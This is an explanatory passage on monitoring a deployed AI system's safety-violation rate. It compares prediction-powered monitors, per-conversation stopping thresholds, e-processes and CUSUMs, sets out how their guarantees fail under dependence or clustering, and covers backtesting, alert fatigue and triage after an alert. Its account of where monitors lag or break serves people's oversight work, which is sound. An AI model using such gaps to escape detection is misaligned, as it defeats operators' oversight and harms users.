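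The method extends a monitor from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which used human labels alone. Both ignore changes in the data that don't make the model's performance worse. They calculate a lower confidence bound that holds on all days at once and raise an alert when the bound exceeds the reference rate plus a tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

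Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 automatic labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The method using both kinds of labels raised an alert around step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alert came at step 450 on average. The automatic labels shortened the delay, but it was still long, even though the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

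Much of the delay occurs because the method tracks the average rate since monitoring began. Suppose the rate is 20 for 90 days and then doubles to 40. With a tolerance of 5, the average must pass 25, which takes another 30 days, and the confidence bound takes longer.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a software tutorial, shows both the benefit and the cost. It simulates 100 graded conversations a week, 20 of which people also review, with a limit of 30% on the hallucination rate. When the true rate stayed at 28%, a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the prediction-powered monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began climbing after week 15, and the monitor raised an alert in week 38. By then the true rate was about 55%.

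The method suits failures that occur in several percent of outputs. For a rate of 20 per 100,000, the human labels add too much noise. If people review 1,000 random turns a day and the grader wrongly flags 50 per 100,000, one day's correction has a standard deviation of about 72 per 100,000. Having people review the flagged replies is much more useful.

### Stopping a single conversation

A monitor can also watch a single conversation and stop it when it turns unsafe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple threshold with more complex sequential tests for this task. A second model gives each step a safety score, and the simple monitor raises an alert at the first score below the threshold. The researchers used labeled examples to choose a threshold that would flag at most a set share of safe conversations. With 100 safe examples and a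 5% target, their simpler formula allows the threshold to flag four of those examples.

On mathematical problems, the sequential tests caught at least as many wrong answers as the simple threshold in some settings, but the simple threshold caught them earlier, after about half of the reasoning steps. In one set of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, one sequential test caught the most failures. The simple threshold did best on another set, where the safety model had been trained for the task. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. At one setting, replacing a dedicated scoring model with the language model's own confidence reduced the share of wrong answers caught from over 90% to about 50%.

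These results don't show that a simple threshold is enough to monitor a violation rate. A conversation ends after a few steps, and the operator has many labeled examples of complete conversations, whereas a violation rate is a single series that never ends and has few past changes to learn from. The false alarm rates also mean different things. When each conversation is tested separately, a 5% false alarm rate would interrupt about 1,250 conversations a day at a service that has 25,000, nearly all of them safe. An operator could use both methods, stopping individual conversations with a threshold and tracking the number of stops with a control chart.

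### Which guarantees survive dependence

Xie argues that statisticians should treat a deployed language model as a sequence of dependent interactions, each consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback. Users change their prompts after seeing a reply, tools feed results back to the model, and retrieval sources change. Methods that assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data doesn't matter, are therefore hard to justify. Xie proposes looking for changes in the distribution of a safety score given everything that came before. When an alert shows that the system has changed, older calibration guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. The paper is a position statement without experiments, but the problem it describes affects most of the guarantees above.

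E-processes and e-detectors don't require independence. Shin and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no data, such as individual graded turns. The chance of a violation may vary and depend on the past in any way, as long as it never exceeds p₀ given that past. The expected multiplier on each turn is then still at most 1.

Clustered violations break this condition. In the earlier example with four users a day and five violations each, the probability of a second violation from the same user is far above p₀. The expected daily multiplier for a bet on 25 is then about 25 instead of 1, so the guarantee is useless. Even 10% daily variation in the true rate raises the expected multiplier to 1.13.

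| Method | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| GLR with a simulated threshold | ARL0 close to the target | Dependence that the simulation leaves out |
| Bayesian detection | Correct probability of a recent change | A wrong hazard rate or count distribution |
| E-process | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α | A chance of violation that sometimes exceeds p₀, given the past |
| E-detector | ARL0 of at least 1/α | The same |
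| Prediction-powered monitoring | Chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit | Outputs that aren't independent, or human labels that aren't a random sample |
| Threshold for single conversations | Limited share of safe conversations flagged | Traffic that differs from the labeled examples |

Counting each user at most once a day reduces the clustering here too. To allow for ordinary variation, the operator can register a rate that normal days rarely exceed, rather than the average. If the true rate averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2, registering 25 and betting on 30 gives an expected multiplier of 0.4, which easily meets the condition. The monitor then can't reliably detect a rise from 20 to 25, so the operator still needs a CUSUM or GLR with a simulated threshold for smaller rises.

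## Testing a detector and acting on its alerts

False alarm rates and detection delays calculated from a Poisson distribution may not hold in real traffic. Before relying on a detector, an operator should run it on past data to see how often it raises false alarms and which changes it misses. Even a good detector will raise some false alarms, so the operator also needs a plan for what to check when an alert arrives.

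### Replaying past data

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, provide a good model for such a test. They took real daily counts of four kinds of illness from emergency departments around Seattle, added simulated outbreaks, and ran six detectors on the results. An AI operator can do much the same with violation counts:

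1. Split the record in two. Use the earlier part to choose settings and the later part for the test.
2. Mark known incidents, grader changes and model releases, so that a correct alert on an old incident doesn't count as a false alarm.
3. Replay the record one day at a time, giving the detector only the labels that existed on that day.
4. Set each detector's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms equally often when nothing has changed.
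5. Add simulated changes of known size, one at a time, and repeat with many start dates.
6. Compare how many changes each detector missed and how long it took to catch the others.

For the running example, the simulated changes could be these:

| Change | Extra violations | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Small jump | 5 a day from the start date on | A slightly worse model version |
| Large jump | 20 a day from the start date on | A broken safeguard |
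| Ramp | Rising from 0 to 20 a day over 60 days | A jailbreak that spreads slowly |
| Short spike | 40 on a single day | A burst of misuse |

The operator should draw each day's number of extra violations from a Poisson distribution with the stated mean, because adding exactly five a day would leave out some of the noise. If the grader catches only 90% of violations, the operator should add 90% as many. The extra violations should also follow the weekly cycle. In simulations of services that are busiest at weekends, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* doubled the outbreak cases on those days.

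Jackson and colleagues started each outbreak on every other day of 2004, which gave 183 tests per outbreak and averaged out weekday and seasonal effects. These tests overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 183 independent ones.

One year of past data can't confirm a low false alarm rate. A detector that averages three false alarms a year will have none in about 5% of years. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* similarly warns that the false alarm rate on a small validation set may, by chance, be lower than on new data. An operator can get a better estimate by simulating long records from blocks of past days, or can compare detectors at a higher alert rate. Jackson and colleagues used one alert per 100 days. They matched detectors on their total alert rate, not just their false alarm rate, because the data probably contained unmarked outbreaks.

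### Why common scores mislead

Suppose a system has four incidents a year, each lasting five days. A detector that never raises an alert is right on 345 days out of 365, so its accuracy is 94.5%.

Scoring a detector by the share of incident days with an alert is not much better. In a 20-day incident, a detector that alerts only on the first day scores 5%. One that alerts only on the last ten days scores 50%, although it is far less useful.

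Another option is to count an incident as caught if there is an alert on any of its days, but random alerts can then easily catch long incidents. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* compared detectors on New York emergency visits, with thresholds that gave alerts on about 5% of ordinary days. A modified version of C2, one of the seven-day EARS rules, caught 40% of the smallest outbreaks that lasted 15 to 32 days. But random alerts on 5% of days would catch a 15-day outbreak 54% of the time, so the 40% is little evidence that the rule can detect these outbreaks.

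Replaying the same days without the added change shows whether the detector would have raised an alert anyway. Leong (2026) ran this kind of control in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The detector raised an alert after 91.5% of simulated changes, but only 86.8% counted as detections when it also had to raise no alert on the matching unchanged data.

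Research on anomaly detection has long used a score with the same flaw, the point-adjusted F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged points that are real anomalies) with recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags). Under "point adjustment", flagging one point inside an anomaly counts as flagging all of it. For example, in a 1,000-day record with one 100-day incident, a detector that flags 5% of days at random would flag about 5 incident days and 45 ordinary ones, for an F1 of 0.07. Point adjustment would almost certainly count all 100 incident days as flagged, which raises the F1 to 0.82.

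The review *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) strongly advises against point-adjusted scores and favors several newer ones, but some of those have problems too. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors several attempts at each of 250 data series and kept only the best score. On affiliation F1, a popular replacement, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on 11% of series, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 98%. For scores based on precision and recall across all thresholds, the figure was only about 8%.

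Average delay can also mislead if it leaves out the changes a detector missed. In one set of simulated outbreaks in *Syndromic surveillance*, EARS C1 caught 69% of outbreaks, with an average delay of 5.4 days, while a method based on seasonal decomposition caught 89%, with an average delay of 6.2 days. C1 may look faster only because it missed the harder cases. A fairer comparison is the share of all changes each detector catches within, say, three and seven days.

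### Tuning on the test record

An operator who tries many settings on one record and reports the best can get a good result by chance, as Lyu's random detectors did. Suppose each setting has a 50% chance of catching any given incident. A single setting then has only a 6% chance of catching all four of a year's incidents, but with 40 independent settings, the chance that at least one catches all four is 92%. Real settings overlap, so the effect is smaller, but the best setting will still usually do worse the following year.

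Published results often rely on thresholds chosen using the test data. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the highest F1. *RATFM* (2025) sets its threshold three standard deviations above the mean of the test data's own anomaly scores. A live monitor can't do either, because it doesn't have the labels or the later data. The New York researchers avoided this problem by choosing settings on data from 2007–2009 and testing them on data from 2010–2011.

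The labels may also be wrong. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found so many errors in popular test sets that a perfect score should make readers suspect a mistake. In some of them, most anomalies came near the end, so an algorithm that flagged the last point would often be right. Many incidents on an operator's list are there only because the old alert rule caught them, so the list is biased too. A new detector that finds different incidents will seem to raise false alarms, so someone should read a sample of replies from the days it flagged before counting those alerts as false.

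### What published comparisons found

No one seems to have published a comparison of detectors on violation rates from a production AI system. The most experience with similar data comes from disease surveillance, although Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues noted in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (2006) that the field had no standard way to evaluate detectors.

At one alert per 100 days, Jackson and colleagues got these results, averaged over 310 outbreak patterns and four illnesses:

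| Method | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 34% |
| EARS C3 | 36% |
| EARS C2 | 39% |
| EWMA, weight 0.4 on the current day | 41% |
| EWMA, weight 0.9 on the current day | 45% |
| Regression with calendar terms | 54% |

The regression used three years of history and adjusted for weekdays, months and holidays. The other methods used baselines of 7 or 28 days without these adjustments, which may explain much of the gap. All six did badly on slow rises. For an illness averaging 35 cases a day, the regression caught 84% of outbreaks that added 35 cases in one day, but only 55–74% when the same number of cases was spread over two days.

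*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series of weekly counts. The table shows six of them, including the two versions of the Farrington regression method.

| Method | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Share of alert weeks that were real |
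|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% | 25.1% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 9.5% |

The CUSUM detected the most outbreaks, but it also raised an alert in almost half of quiet weeks. Bédubourg and Le Strat used the software's default settings instead of adjusting the methods to have the same false alarm rate, so their results don't show whether a CUSUM would be better or worse than the others if those rates were equal.

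The New York study did match its methods, and the CUSUM came last. It caught 10% of the largest one-day spikes, compared with 75% for the modified C2 and 95% for the best two methods. A CUSUM isn't designed for one-day spikes, but this one also did badly on long outbreaks. It tracked the residuals from a regression that was fitted to the last eight weeks and included a trend, and that regression probably absorbed part of each rise. The result is therefore a reason to avoid a sliding baseline, but it isn't evidence against a CUSUM with a fixed reference.

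*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that, on real outbreaks in Western Australia, a CUSUM identified important outbreaks significantly more often than the EARS rules did. EARS was quicker, however, when it caught an outbreak in its first week. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which single-day limits were slightly faster for large jumps and CUSUMs were much faster for small ones.

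Using weekly totals can delay detection. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* ran the revised Farrington method on seven-day totals and an English regression method, RAMMIE, on daily counts. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. Some of that lead may come from its looser threshold, since it raised alerts on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for Farrington.

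Leong's study is the closest to AI monitoring. Leong simulated streams of scores from four safety classifiers and compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the simulated change was from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much larger than a rise from 20 to 40 violations per 100,000 turns. The false-alarm result is more useful to an operator. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied traffic until Leong recalibrated the thresholds on similar traffic.

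The disease studies are good evidence for adjusting for weekdays and comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate, since violation counts have the same kinds of noise and cycles. Their detection percentages don't carry over, because they depend on the size of each outbreak relative to the noise. Outbreaks usually fade, whereas a faulty model version keeps producing violations until someone fixes it, so a slow detector has more chances to catch the fault, provided its baseline doesn't rise along with the violations. The regression also used three years of history, which is more than most AI operators have.

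### How many alerts are real

Suppose the violation rate really changes four times a year, the detector catches 90% of these changes, and it also raises twelve false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

(4 × 0.9) / (4 × 0.9 + 12) = 3.6 / 15.6 = 23%

Cutting false alarms to four a year would raise the share of alerts that reflect real changes to 47% if the detector still caught 90% of changes. A stricter threshold will probably miss more changes, and if it caught only 70%, the share would be 41%.

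Real outbreaks show the same effect. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* tested detectors on Peruvian navy data from 2009 to 2011. At one site, they detected the only outbreak and raised no alert in 97.4% of the other weeks, yet only 20% of their alerts were real. In contrast, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* put an outbreak into every simulated year, so over 97% of each method's alerts were real. An operator should therefore calculate the share of alerts that are real from its own history of changes, not take it from a published test.

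The share of alerts that are real also depends on when they come. Suppose the operator releases twelve updates a year, and three of the four real changes come from updates. If the detector catches one of those three, it does so within three days of the update. The 36 days just after updates then contain an average of 2.7 real alerts and 1.2 false ones, so about 70% of the alerts in that period are real. At other times, only about 8% are real.

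### Alert fatigue and two-window rules

People who receive mostly false alerts start to ignore them or check them less carefully, which is known as alert fatigue. Bédubourg and Le Strat warn that false alarms can overwhelm epidemiologists with verification work. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of a handbook on keeping online services reliable, gives an extreme example. A rule that checks the error rate every ten minutes could send 144 alerts a day while the service still met its monthly target.

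Google's solution starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The 0.1% that may fail is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget in exactly 30 days. An alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds a limit over both a long window and a short one. The long window shows that the problem has used a meaningful part of the budget, and the short one shows that it is still happening. With windows of one hour and five minutes, the alert stops about five minutes after a fix instead of an hour.

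An operator can treat an absolute ceiling on the violation rate as the objective. With a ceiling of 30 per 100,000 and 100,000 graded turns a day, the budget is 900 violations in 30 days. Google's recommended settings then give these limits, if traffic is even through the day:

| Notification | Windows | Burn rate above | Violations needed in the long window | Violations needed in the short window |
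|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page someone now | 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | 19 | 2 |
| Page someone now | 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | 46 | 4 |
| Open a ticket | 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | 91 | 8 |
| Open a ticket | 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | 91 | 8 |

At the normal rate of 20 violations a day, the system produces about 60 in three days, so false tickets are rare. If the rate doubles, it produces 120 in three days and would usually open a ticket within two or three days. A lasting rise to 25 a day would rarely open one, because that rate is still below the ceiling. These rules measure the amount of harm rather than whether the rate has changed, so they don't replace a CUSUM.

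The same idea improves a running weekly total. If the violation rate doubled for five days before a fix, the total would typically stay above its limit of 175.5 for another five days. If the rule also requires at least 29 violations today, the alert clears on the first normal day 97% of the time. However, when the true rate is 25 a day, only 24% of days reach 29, so the extra condition delays alerts for small rises.

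Requiring several high days in a row works less well. Google advises against it because, as with run rules, one good reading restarts the count. At a rate of 30 violations a day, the chance that any given three consecutive days all exceed the three-sigma limit is less than 2%.

Two-window rules are also unsuitable for very rare violations. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately. With a ceiling of one violation per million turns, the budget in the running example would be only three violations a month, so it makes more sense to review each one.

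### What to check after an alert

The team should check the possible causes in the following order. Quick data checks come first because a fault in the data would make the later comparisons meaningless.

| Check | What to look for | If it explains the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data completeness | Missing turns, duplicates or a partly graded day | Repair the data and run the rule again |
| 2. Grader version | A new model, prompt or policy text, or a change in flags on the fixed set of borderline replies | Regrade stored turns and recalculate the baseline |
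| 3. Sampling | An unusual share of any product, region or conversation length | Correct the weights or draw a new sample |
| 4. Traffic mix | A higher raw rate but a steady standardized rate | Find out which risky use has grown and whether it needs new safeguards |
| 5. Model or prompt change | A rise in only one version, starting on its release date | Compare the versions and consider reversing the change |
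| 6. Concentrated misuse | A few users or near-identical prompts behind most of the extra violations | Restrict the accounts and fix the weakness they found |

One cause may explain only part of a rise. Suppose the grader flags 45 replies in a day instead of the usual 20, and regrading shows that a new grader version accounts for 12 of them. The remaining 33 are just below the alert level of 34, but chance alone would produce 33 or more only about once in 200 days, so the team should go on to check the next cause on the list.

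For severe violations, someone should read the flagged replies immediately while others check the data. New York's analysts also look early on at the individual visits behind an alert. They check for unusual patterns in age, time or outcome, then call the hospital if something looks suspicious.

### Matching the response to the severity

The team should decide in advance who gets each alert and what they may do before they know the cause:

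| Severity | Example | Notification | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Usable weapons instructions | Page for every credible case | Restrict the feature or reverse the release while investigating |
| Serious | Unsafe replies about self-harm | Page when the rate triggers an alert | Complete all six checks the same day |
| Mild | A breach of tone | Ticket | Check on the next working day |

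The share of alerts that are real helps in deciding whether to reverse a release before the checks are complete. If 23% are real, an early reversal is worthwhile on average when the harm it would prevent in the case of a real alert is more than 4.3 times the cost of reversing. Just after an update, when 70% are real, the harm needs to be only 1.4 times the cost. Reading the first ten or twenty flagged replies can change these odds within minutes.

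### Restarting the detector

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* notes that a CUSUM has to restart from its initial value after it detects a change. When to restart depends on what the team finds:

- If the data were faulty, correct them and recalculate the sum from the first affected day. Setting it to zero could erase evidence of a real rise.
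- If the team has fixed a real problem, restart at zero on the first full day after the fix and keep the old reference. The detector then also tests whether the fix worked.
- If someone with the authority to do so has accepted the new rate, restart with a new reference.
- If nobody can find a cause, restart at zero but keep the case open.

In the last case, a second alert is strong evidence of a real change. The CUSUM from the running example has an ARL0 of about 370 days, so the chance of another false alarm within two weeks of a restart is less than 4%. If the true rate has risen to 25, the CUSUM will usually alert again in that time.
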